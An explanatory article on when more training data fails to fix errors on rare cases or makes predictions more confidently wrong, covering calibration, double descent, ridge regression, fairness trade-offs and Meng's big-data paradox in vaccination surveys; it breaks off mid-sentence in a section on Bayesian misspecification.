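# Whether more training data reduces error on rare cases, and when it produces confident wrong predictions

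## What rare cases, added data and confidence mean

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort inputs into categories. Engineers collect inputs that are each paired with the right answer, called a label, such as photographs with the name of the bird or patient records with the diagnosis. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its answers fit the labels. All the inputs that share a label make up a class.

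Training a classifier on more examples usually makes it more accurate. Researchers have plotted this relation, called the learning curve, since the 1960s, and it also holds for modern neural networks. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, point out that the usual claim assumes the new, existing and test examples all come from the same population. The curve also describes average performance. If one input in a hundred is of some rare kind, a model can get all of those wrong and still be right 99% of the time. Its average can keep improving while those answers stay wrong or become more confidently wrong. Whether more data corrects these errors depends mostly on which data is added and which input features the model uses.

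### Rare classes, rare cases and groups

A rare class is a label that few examples carry. In Gary Weiss's *Mining with Rarity*, 41 of 937 satellite images show oil slicks, so "oil slick" is a rare class. A rare case is an input of a kind that makes up a small share of the training data, whatever its label. Weiss's example is an uncommon form of cancer that produces its own pattern of blood test results, though the patient may carry the same label as hundreds of others. Common classes also contain rare cases. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes doves and sparrows as typical birds and a penguin as an atypical one. A penguin would still be a rare case in a collection full of photographs labelled "bird".

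Yuksekgonul and colleagues also measure each kind of rarity. A class y scores −log P(y), so a label on one example in a hundred scores 4.6 and a label on half the examples scores 0.7. An input x scores minus the logarithm of its density within the class where that density is highest. A penguin scores high because few birds look like it, and it looks even less like anything else. In the several image and text classifiers they tested, accuracy fell and overconfidence rose as these scores increased.

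Rarity can be absolute or relative, and Weiss counts both as obstacles. If a type of case makes up one per cent of the data, a set of a thousand examples contains only ten, which may be too few to learn from. A set of ten million contains a hundred thousand, which may be plenty, but they still have only one per cent of the weight in the average error.

A group is a subset of the data that shares both a label and some other attribute. *Mind the GAP* (2024) describes a standard test case, the CelebA dataset of celebrity photographs, where the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender. Non-blond women make up 44% of the photographs, non-blond men 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1%. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the smallest group contains 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. "Blond" is the minority class, blond men are the minority group, and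 the dataset has class imbalance, meaning that one label is far more common than another. Gender is a spurious feature here because most of the blond photographs show women, but gender does not determine hair colour. A model that relies on a spurious feature takes a shortcut.

### Loss, confidence and calibration

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how bad each answer is, averaged over the n training examples:

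L = (1/n) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n).

Every example has the same weight, 1/n, so common kinds of input dominate the sum. Weiss similarly notes that with a class split of 90 to 10, accuracy counts performance on the majority class nine times as much as performance on the minority class.

Most classifiers give a probability to every possible label, and the usual loss is the log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, 4.6 when it is 0.01 and 6.9 when it is 0.001. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses, though each further tenfold drop in that probability adds only 2.3. Log loss is a proper loss, so if 30% of the inputs with identical features have a certain label, the average loss over them is lowest when the model gives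 that label a probability of 0.3.

The model's answer is the label with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Error is the share of answers that are wrong. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives a label probability 0.4 on many inputs, about 40% of them should have that label. Calibration alone doesn't make predictions useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. A model can also be calibrated over all inputs but poorly calibrated within one class or group.

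Minimizing a proper loss does not guarantee even overall calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which each input is a single number. Half the inputs belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1; the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression cannot produce those steps, because it turns a weighted sum of features into a probability along a smooth S-shaped curve. Its best fit rises through the overlap, so it predicts probabilities above one half for some inputs whose true probability is one half.

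Neural networks can adjust their outputs more flexibly and are often well calibrated, but an earlier generation of image classifiers was not. Błasiok and colleagues suggest a heuristic explanation. Engineers trained those models to fit small datasets perfectly, and at that point a low training loss is weak evidence of a low loss on new inputs.

Researchers report worst-group error, the error rate on the group where the model does worst, because a model can fail on a small group and still have a low average error. A hair-colour classifier that gets every CelebA photograph of a blond man wrong and every other photograph right has about 1% average error and 100% worst-group error.

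### When training data and real inputs differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sorts the common kinds by what stays stable. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Shift | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How likely each label is, given the input | The mix of inputs | A clinic's patients get older, but the risk at each age does not move |
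| Label shift | What the inputs of each class look like | How common each class is | Flu season brings more flu with the usual symptoms |
| Concept shift | Nothing, necessarily | How likely each label is, given the input | A hospital redefines a diagnosis |
| Subpopulation shift | The rule for the task | The proportions of the groups | A photo collection gains more blond men |

Zhao warns against naming a shift before checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, separates subpopulation shift from the harder case where the test data come from places absent from training, such as a hospital that contributed no records.

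### Models that fit every training example

Many neural networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have far more adjustable numbers than training examples. Such a network can fit every training example exactly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that many different settings of the numbers achieve this fit, but most of them work poorly on new inputs. The network's predictions on new inputs therefore depend on which setting training reaches.

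Logistic regression shows this in its simplest form. The model computes a score w·x, a weighted sum of the features x with weights w, and gives one of the two labels the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). Suppose a straight boundary puts every training example on its correct side. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that this is very likely when there are far more features than examples. Doubling all the weights then lowers the loss without moving the boundary, because every correct label gets a higher probability. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights grow without limit during training.

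While the weights grow, their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent, the standard method of taking repeated small steps downhill on the loss, approaches the maximum-margin classifier. This is the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points of both classes. Gradient descent approaches it because the loss has an exponential tail. An example at distance m on the correct side of the boundary pulls on the weights with a strength of roughly e^(−gm), where g is the overall size of the weights. When g is 5, an example at distance 1 pulls about 150 times as hard as one at distance 2; when g is 10, it pulls about 22,000 times as hard. In the limit, only the nearest points determine the boundary, so adding even ten thousand examples well inside their own side doesn't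 change it.

Real training stops short of the maximum-margin direction. The gap shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. A lasting penalty on large weights generally leads to a different boundary, and so can Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. According to the earlier work that *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) summarises, Adam reaches the same limit as gradient descent if a small stabilising constant in its formula stays fixed above zero, but reaches a boundary based on another measure of distance if the constant is absent. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that feeding in examples one at a time can change the limit again. The maximum-margin result is therefore a good guide to the mechanism but a rougher guide to how any particular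 network behaves.

As the weights grow, the model also becomes more confident in its wrong predictions. Suppose a new input lies at distance 0.2 on the wrong side of the boundary. The wrong answer gets probability 0.73 with weights of size 5 and 0.993 with weights of size 25. The log loss on that input rises from 1.3 to 5.0, even though the boundary has not moved. Soudry and colleagues observed the same effect in an image network. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through its training data, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its log loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

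### Four ways of adding data

Someone who wants a larger training set can draw more examples from the same mixture, so that common and rare kinds grow in step. They can add examples of the majority only, which are often the cheapest to find. They can go looking for the rare group. Or they can bring in a new source, such as another hospital or website, which may change the proportions and also the relation between inputs and labels. (Two techniques change the balance without any new data: subsampling discards majority examples until the classes or groups are equal in size, and reweighting keeps everything but counts minority examples more heavily.)

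Suppose a clinic has records of 100 patients with the same fever. Ninety-nine had flu, and one, who had just come back from the tropics, had malaria. The records mention travel, but the model doesn't use it, so it must give every patient the same probability p of malaria. Its average log loss is −0.99 log(1 − p) − 0.01 log p, which is lowest at p = 0.01. The model therefore predicts flu with 99% confidence for the next traveller with malaria, at a log loss of 4.6. This equals the label's rarity score in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' measure, because the model's answer reflects only how common each illness is.

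Now the clinic adds 900 flu records. The predicted probability of malaria drops to 0.001, and the traveller's log loss rises to 6.9. The average loss on the training records falls from 0.056 to 0.008, so anyone who watches only the average would think the predictions had improved. If the clinic instead doubles both original counts, to 198 flu records and 2 malaria records, the probability and both losses stay the same, as they would with a million records in that proportion.

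The model is calibrated on average throughout, because its probability always equals the share of malaria in its training records. After the 900 extra flu records, that probability is 0.001, which matches the enlarged file but matches the share of malaria among the patients in the waiting room only if the disease has become that rare there too.

Now suppose the model uses the travel field, so that patients who stayed at home no longer affect its estimate of the chance of malaria among travellers. After a single traveller with malaria, minimising the log loss exactly would set that chance to 1, which is also overconfident. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one imaginary case of each outcome, so that r travellers who all had malaria give an estimate of (r + 1)/(r + 2). The table shows the probability the model assigns to malaria when the next traveller has it, with the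 log loss in brackets. All the malaria patients in the table are travellers, and all the flu patients stayed at home.

| Records | Travel ignored | Travel used |
|---|---|---|
| Start: 99 flu, 1 malaria | 0.010 (4.6) | 0.67 (0.41) |
| More of the same mixture: 198 flu, 2 malaria | 0.010 (4.6) | 0.75 (0.29) |
| More of the majority: 999 flu, 1 malaria | 0.001 (6.9) | 0.67 (0.41) |
| More of the rare group: 99 flu, 10 malaria | 0.092 (2.4) | 0.92 (0.09) |
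| New source with 80 flu, 20 malaria: 179 flu, 21 malaria | 0.105 (2.3) | 0.96 (0.04) |

Once the model uses travel history, its estimate depends on the number of rare examples, and more data from the same mixture helps because it includes some of them. If the model ignores travel history, adding nine malaria records makes the mistake smaller but doesn't correct it. The added records also make predictions worse for patients who stayed at home, because the model now gives each of them a 9% chance of malaria.

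The last row depends on an assumption about the new clinic's 20 travellers. If they had been somewhere without malaria and had flu, the estimate for travellers would fall to 2/23, about 0.09. This concept shift would make the model confidently wrong even though it uses the right field.

Real models mostly fall somewhere between the two columns. *Representation Matters* (2021) models each group's error as a function of both the group's own count and the total count, so data from other groups can help. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) cites cases in which raising a group's share of the data had little or no effect, and proposes that the benefit depends on how far apart the groups lie in the model's internal representation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues prove that when a logistic regression model has the correct form and uses every feature, overconfidence is still worse on atypical inputs,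 but the difference is larger in small samples, so ordinary data collection reduces it.

The "travel ignored" column resembles an experiment from the 1990s. According to Weiss's *Research on Small Disjuncts*, Holte, Acker and Porter showed in 1989 that learned rules covering only a few training examples, called small disjuncts, are very error-prone. Weiss (1995), in *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts*, traced much of this error to rare cases, which exist in the population regardless of what a program learns. Weiss created artificial data with 32 distinct inputs, some of them 16 times as frequent as others, and trained a decision-tree program on 1,000 examples, enough to include every input. Weiss then deleted one of the five features. Inputs that had differed only in that feature became identical, so the program gave them all the answer that fit the more common one. In one of the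 two tasks, the error was 0% on the three most frequent bands of inputs and 85% on the rarest. With all five features but only 125 examples, the error on that rarest band was 26%, because the training set lacked some of its inputs, which a larger sample would include.

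## How a larger fair sample can raise error in linear regression

More data can raise the error of linear regression, one of the simplest models in statistics, even when the model has all the features it needs and every new example is an independent draw from the population it will face.

### Why error peaks when examples match features

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a label. Each input x is a list of d features, and the outcome is y = β·x + noise, where β holds the d true weights and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Least squares estimates β from n examples by choosing the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors.

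With more examples than features, only one set of weights achieves that minimum. With fewer examples than features, the model is overparameterised, and infinitely many sets of weights fit every example exactly. Minimum-norm least squares picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent ends at the same weights if it starts from zero, because each step only adds multiples of the training inputs.

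Suppose there are two features and the true weights are (1, 0). The first training input is (1, 0), with outcome 1, so the minimum-norm fit is (1, 0), which is exactly right. The second input is (1, 0.1), nearly a copy of the first, and noise has raised its outcome from 1 to 1.5. The only weights that fit both examples are (1, 5). For a new input (0, 1), where the true answer is 0, the model now predicts 5. The second example was fairly sampled, but its input differs from the first by only 0.1 in the second feature, so fitting the noise of 0.5 requires a weight of 5 on that feature.

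The general version uses the singular values of the data matrix, which has one row per example. Each singular value s measures how strongly the training inputs cover one of a set of perpendicular directions. Noise adds σ²/s² to the squared error of the weights in that direction, so weakly covered directions contribute the most error.

When the number of examples n is far below the number of features d, random inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, and every covered direction has a large singular value. As n approaches d, a new input lies mostly within the span of the earlier ones, and the part outside it has a squared length of about d − n. For independent Gaussian features with variance 1, the smallest singular value is roughly √d − √n. With 100 features, it falls from about 2.9 at 50 examples to about 0.5 at 90. Once n exceeds d, no uncovered directions remain, and further examples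 increase the small singular values.

### The size of the peak

The excess error is the expected squared error on a new input beyond the noise variance σ², which no model can avoid. Gaussian features are isotropic when they vary equally in all directions. With variance 1, the average excess error over training sets is

(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ² n/(d − n − 1) when n < d − 1, and

σ² d/(n − d − 1) when n > d + 1,

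where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. The term (1 − n/d)‖β‖² is the part of the signal that lies in directions the training inputs don't cover, and it shrinks steadily. The other terms come from noise. At n = d − 1, d and d + 1 the average is infinite.

The table lists their values for d = 100, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.25. The last column gives approximate values for ridge regression, a remedy explained below.

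| Examples | Uncovered signal | Noise | Excess error | With tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 0.35 |
| 135 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Least squares needs at least 135 examples to get a lower error than it gets with 50. Between 75 and 125 examples, it does worse than always predicting zero, which ignores the features and has an excess error of 1.

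Nakkiran (2019) isolated this effect in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. It is known as sample-wise double descent because error falls, rises and falls again as the sample grows. Nakkiran used 1,000 features and a noise variance of 0.01, and averaged 50 trials at each sample size. With so little noise, error starts rising only at about 900 examples. The measured error peaked at 1,000 examples and closely followed large-d versions of the formulas, which drop the −1 from the denominators. For the example in the table, these versions give errors of 0.75, 2.35 and 0.25 at 50, 90 and 200 examples.

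A few training sets with extremely large errors could in principle make the average error infinite. In *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, Li, Xie and Wang (2020) derived how the error varies around its average. With 100 features, they found pairs of sample sizes below 100 for which the 95% band for the error at the larger size lies entirely above the band at the smaller size. The error therefore rises for typical training sets too.

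Researchers had seen the peak long before it had this name. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to 1989, when Vallet, Cailton and Refregier found it in experiments with minimum-norm classifiers on artificial data. Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical account in 1990. In 2000 Duin published similar curves for real data, varying the number of features instead of the number of examples. Duin's linear support vector machine, a maximum-margin method, showed no peak, so the effect depends on the fitting rule as well as the ratio of examples to features.

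### What a tuned penalty can and cannot fix

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ times the sum of squared weights. The penalty discourages the huge weights that an exact fit to noise requires. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that with isotropic Gaussian features and the best λ, expected error never rises with n, whatever the number of features. The best λ is dσ²/‖β‖², or 25 in the example above, and larger values also prevent any rise.

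With that penalty, the excess error is the average over training sets of a sum with one term per direction:

σ²/(s² + λ), with s = 0 for a direction that the training inputs don't cover.

With the penalty, an uncovered direction contributes σ²/λ to the error, which is 0.01 in the example, and any coverage reduces that contribution. If a matrix's singular values are listed in order, with zeros for the uncovered directions, adding a row never lowers any value in the list, so the sum of the contributions cannot rise. Without the penalty, a direction with singular value 0.5 contributes 0.25/0.25 = 1, a hundred times as much as it would if it were uncovered.

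Real features rarely vary equally in all directions. In a simulation with 30 features, 15 of them with ten times the variance of the others, Nakkiran and colleagues found two peaks in error, near 15 and 30 examples, and tuned ridge removed both. They conjectured that tuned ridge removes such peaks for all Gaussian features. Patil and Du proved this in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) for the limit where examples and features grow together in a fixed ratio, and their proof also covers many non-Gaussian features. It does not settle the conjecture for finite samples. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) shows that tuning is essential, since error can still rise with more data if the penalty stays fixed.

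Even with the best penalty for each sample size, a larger sample can raise expected error on some populations. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed one with two kinds of input. The common kind makes up 98% of draws, uses only the first feature and always has outcome 1. The rare kind makes up 2%, uses only the second feature and has outcome +20 or −20 at random, so the best linear prediction for the rare kind is 0. With one training example and the best penalty for that sample size, the expected squared error is just under 8.157. With two examples and the penalty retuned, it is just over 8.179.

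The rise in error is small and comes almost entirely from the common input. A second example nearly doubles the chance that the training set contains a rare input, whose outcome is pure noise. The best penalty therefore increases from about 0.17 to 0.64. The larger penalty keeps the rare input's contribution to the excess error at about 0.117. Because the same penalty applies to both kinds of input, it also shrinks the prediction for the common input, whose contribution grows from 0.039 to 0.062.

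### Other ways for the curve to rise

*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) includes cases where more data raises error for reasons other than n being close to d. In one pattern, called dipping, error falls at first, then rises and never recovers, even with unlimited data. Dipping requires that no available model is correct and that training minimises a different measure from the one used for evaluation. For example, training might minimise log loss while evaluation counts wrong answers. In an extreme case from Ben-David and colleagues, every linear classifier trained on a standard kind of loss approaches an error rate near 100%.

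Training on the same loss used for evaluation rules out dipping, but expected loss can still rise as the sample grows. Loog, Viering and Mey showed in 2019 that, for squared loss and several others, given any sample size, there is a population where expected loss rises at that size before eventually recovering.

Predicting a fair coin with Laplace's rule is a simple example of a temporary rise in error. Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, which happens to be exactly right, and the log loss is 0.693. The first flip can only move the estimate away from 1/2. The side that came up gets a probability of 2/3, and the expected log loss rises to 0.752.

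*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) reports how often error rises with more training data on real datasets, using learning curves for common methods on 72 curated classification datasets. Error rose significantly somewhere on 11.1% of the curves. About 4.4% had a peak, and 7.1% ended significantly above an earlier low point, though some of those might recover with more data. The paper classes 1.5% of decision-tree curves as irregular, compared with 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of least squares whose error peaks when n is about d. These irregular curves include some with abrupt improvements. The study used default settings throughout, so it is unclear how many of the rises careful tuning would remove.

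### Learning rules whose error never rises

A learning rule is monotone if its expected error never rises with n, whatever the population. A rule that ignores its data is monotone but useless. In a 1996 textbook, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured that no monotone classification rule could approach the lowest possible error on every population. According to Loog and Viering, Pestov disproved this by constructing such a rule, and Bousquet and colleagues then found a general way to convert a classification method into a monotone one.

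An earlier, simpler method keeps the current model unless one trained on more data does significantly better on held-out examples. With high probability, error then stays level or falls, but learning can be slower because the method sometimes rejects a better model.

These results are for classification, where the loss on one example cannot exceed 1. Loog and Viering left open whether regression has similar rules. They also asked whether maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, is monotone when the model has the correct form. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves monotonicity for several families of distributions, including Gaussians with unknown variances and correlations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found the proofs. The result covers linear regression with Gaussian features and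 noise when error is measured by log loss.

This is consistent with the peak. When n is at most d, least squares fits every example exactly, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the noise variance is zero. The model's predictions then carry no uncertainty, and the log loss is infinite. With 100 features, the average log loss becomes finite only at 103 examples, then falls with each additional example. At 50 examples, squared error was moderate, but a model that also estimated its uncertainty would have been so overconfident that its log loss was infinite.

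### When a better estimate costs one group

A monotone rule controls the average error over all inputs, so error can still rise on some of them. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies this for two groups, red and blue, that have different true weights but must share one linear model. The target is the set of weights that minimises λ times the red group's error plus (1 − λ) times the blue group's, where λ is now the importance of the red group. The model estimates these weights from a finite sample.

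Suppose the regression has one feature, with the same spread in both groups and a true weight of 1 for red and 0 for blue. If red makes up 90% of the population, then λ = 0.9 and the target weight is 0.9. The table shows the excess errors at the target and at two estimates that miss it by 0.1.

| Shared weight | Red | Blue | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 (target) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
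| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The target weight, 0.9, is by definition the one with the lowest weighted total error, so missing it in either direction raises that total. A miss of 0.1 raises it by 0.01. The same miss lowers the blue group's error by 0.17 if the estimate is too low and raises it by 0.19 if the estimate is too high. If a small sample happened to give 0.8 and a larger one gave 0.9, the larger sample's estimate would be better overall but would raise the blue group's error by 0.17.

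Fallah and colleagues prove the general version. When an estimate misses the target weights by δ, the change in the weighted total depends only on δ², but the change in each group's error also includes a term proportional to δ, which can be positive or negative. Small misses therefore barely affect the total but can shift a good deal of error from one group to the other. A miss can lower the error of at most one group. If the model's designer knows how the features vary within each group, and they vary equally in all directions, a given group's error falls with probability close to one half in large samples.

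These gains depend on which sample happens to be drawn. If estimates of 0.8 and 1.0 are equally likely, the blue group's average excess error is 0.82, slightly above the 0.81 at the target weight of 0.9. Fallah and colleagues show that when feature variances and correlations are known, both groups do worse on average with an estimate than with the target. A small sample therefore doesn't help the blue group on average. But a larger one only brings the shared weight closer to 0.9, where the blue group's excess error is still 81 times the red group's.

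## How a larger biased survey gives a surer wrong answer

Every training set in the regression examples was a fair sample of the population. Many large datasets are not, because some people are more likely to be included than others. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove this bias, but it does shrink the usual margin of error, which assumes a random sample.

### Vaccination surveys with a known answer

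In early 2021 several online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Survey researchers seldom know the true answer, but here the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a count of the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. The table shows how far each overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by mid-May.

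| Survey | Where respondents came from | Responses | Overestimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | Households with a known phone number or email address | 75,000 a wave | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by post | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 |

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The Axios–Ipsos intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Household Pulse intervals missed it in almost every wave, and the Delphi–Facebook intervals were narrower still. Errors in the CDC's count cannot explain these misses. If that count were off by 5%, the Delphi–Facebook survey would still have been 14 to 20 points too high.

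*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gap in India. Between May and September 2021, an average of 34.6% of adults had received a first dose, according to government records. The Indian version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses a week, gave an estimate of 71.4%, which was 37 percentage points too high. A telephone survey with 2,700 responses a week was 14 points too high.

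Both Facebook surveys overrepresented educated people. In India, 74% of the weighted sample had a college education, compared with 13% of adults. In the United States, people with no education beyond high school made up 39% of adults but 21% of the weighted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated.

A small survey can be badly wrong too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, a study of 34 German vaccination surveys, found errors from −10.7 to +17.8 points, and 29 of the surveys missed the official figure by more than chance would explain. But a small survey has a wide margin of error, which gives readers a reason not to trust it too much.

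### Meng's identity

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the error of a sample average. For each person in a population of N people, let Y be 1 if they are vaccinated and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the dataset includes their answer and 0 if not. If the dataset has n answers, it includes a share f = n/N of the population, which is also the average of R.

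The sample average is the sum of R × Y divided by the sum of R. Dividing both sums by N gives

sample average = average(R × Y) / f.

Subtracting the population average of Y gives

error = [average(R × Y) − f × average(Y)] / f.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1 and has average f, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of Y,

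error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The correlation ρ measures how strongly people's answers are related to whether they respond, the middle term measures how little of the population the dataset covers, and σ measures how much people's answers vary. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to respond, provided their recorded answers are true.

In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N. For the 255 million adults in the United States, that is 0.00006. Nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because R is 1 for everyone in it. Bradley and colleagues could calculate ρ only because they had the CDC's count.

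The average correlation in the Indian survey was 0.0038, about half the 0.0073 in the American survey, but the Indian error was three times as large. The Indian survey had fewer responses from a bigger population, so its middle term averaged 213, compared with 33 for the American survey.

### What 250,000 responses are worth

The effective sample size is the size m of a simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error. When m is much smaller than N, that squared error is about σ²/m. Setting it equal to the square of Meng's formula gives

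σ²/m = ρ² × ((1 − f)/f) × σ², so m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²).

Suppose 250,000 of 255 million adults respond, half of all adults are vaccinated, and the correlation ρ between being vaccinated and responding is 0.005. Meng estimated a correlation of about this size, but negative, between supporting Donald Trump and responding to a large 2016 election survey. Then (1 − f)/f is 1,019, and the effective sample size is 1/(1,019 × 0.000025), or about 39. The square root of 1,019 is 31.9, so the error is 0.005 × 31.9 × 0.5, or 8 percentage points. The survey's estimate is therefore 58% vaccinated, with a naive margin of error of only 0.2 points.

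Because so few people respond, even a correlation as small as 0.005 implies a large relative difference in response rates. About 11.4 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults respond, compared with 8.2 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults, so vaccinated adults are 38% more likely to respond.

If the surveyors send out more invitations and both response rates rise in proportion, vaccinated people still make up 58% of the sample, and the effective sample size is 39 in every row of the table.

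| Responses | Correlation | Error (points) | Naive margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.0016 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| 250,000 | 0.0050 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 million | 0.016 | 8.0 | 0.06 |
| 25 million | 0.053 | 8.0 | 0.02 |

Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The extra responses do not increase the error, but they shrink the margin of error, so the estimate misses by more multiples of that margin. If the correlation stayed at 0.005 instead, 2.5 million responses would cut the error to 2.5 points. But the survey would have to become less biased as it grew, with vaccinated people only 11% more likely to respond.

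*Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post about the American results, points out that a dataset covering almost everyone is safe. If it includes 99% of the population, the missing 1% can change a percentage by at most one point. But half the population is not enough. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, answers from 115 million of 230 million eligible voters are worth no more than 400 random ones.

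### Comparisons that survive the bias

The Facebook survey's designers accept that it overestimated vaccination, but they built it to detect local changes quickly. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) object that Meng's formula measures the survey's accuracy only for a single national average. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the Facebook survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

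They explain the growing national error with a simple model. Half the population is in group A and half is in group B. Members of group A are twice as likely to be vaccinated and four times as likely to respond, so they supply 80% of the responses. The table adds illustrative vaccination rates.

| | Group A | Group B | True average | Survey estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the campaign | 20% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
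| Later | 80% | 40% | 60% | 72% |

The error grows from 3 points to 12, although nobody's chance of responding has changed. The survey correctly shows a large rise, but puts it at 54 points instead of 45. Bradley and colleagues observed this kind of exaggeration in both large surveys and warned against trusting even the trends in those surveys.

Yang and colleagues measured how well the American Facebook survey estimated weekly changes. The median effective sample size was about 10,000, compared with 15 for the overall rate. That comparison makes the survey look somewhat better than it was, because weekly changes are small. The median error was 0.7 points when the true rate was rising by between 3 and 4 points a week, so the survey overstated a typical rise by about a fifth. The survey also estimated the gap between women's and men's vaccination rates at 5 points instead of 7. The effective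 sample size for that gap was about 2,000, because much of the bias affected both sexes and cancelled out.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that some of the error may come from untrue answers. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, and the possible answers were themselves, a relative, someone else, or nobody. Unvaccinated people may have found that question easier to answer truthfully. Nobody gave both versions to the same population, so the size of this effect is unknown.

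### What reweighting can repair

Survey researchers reweight responses to match a sample to known population shares. In the two-group model, group A supplies 80% of responses but makes up 50% of the population, so its members get a weight of 50/80 and group B's members get a weight of 50/20. The weighted estimate is half of 80% plus half of 40%, which equals the true 60%.

Weighting a survey to match each group's share of the population removes all of the bias only if, within each group, vaccinated and unvaccinated people are equally likely to respond. Household Pulse weighted its responses by education, race, age and sex, and its estimate of the vaccination rate was still 14 percentage points too high. Political views and rural residence, which the survey did not weight on, may explain some of the remaining error.

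Bradley and colleagues tested how much the choice of weights mattered by reweighting one Axios–Ipsos wave by age and gender, the variables the Facebook survey used. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's estimate was 11 points too high at the time. Most of the difference therefore came from who was in the sample before any weighting.

Weighting can also increase sampling error, because a few responses dominate the average when the weights vary widely. In Household Pulse, weighting raised the sampling variance by a factor of 4.4 to 4.8, so 75,000 responses had the precision of about 16,000. Weighting cannot correct for a group that has no respondents.

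### When no candidate is right

More data can produce the same false certainty even when the sample is fair, if the model cannot represent the truth. This is clearest in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which gives a weight to each candidate description of the world. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed data under that candidate, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. These new weights are called the posterior.

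According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to study, in 1966, what the posterior does with unlimited data when every candidate is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general result for independent observations. The posterior concentrates near the candidate P with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution P₀:

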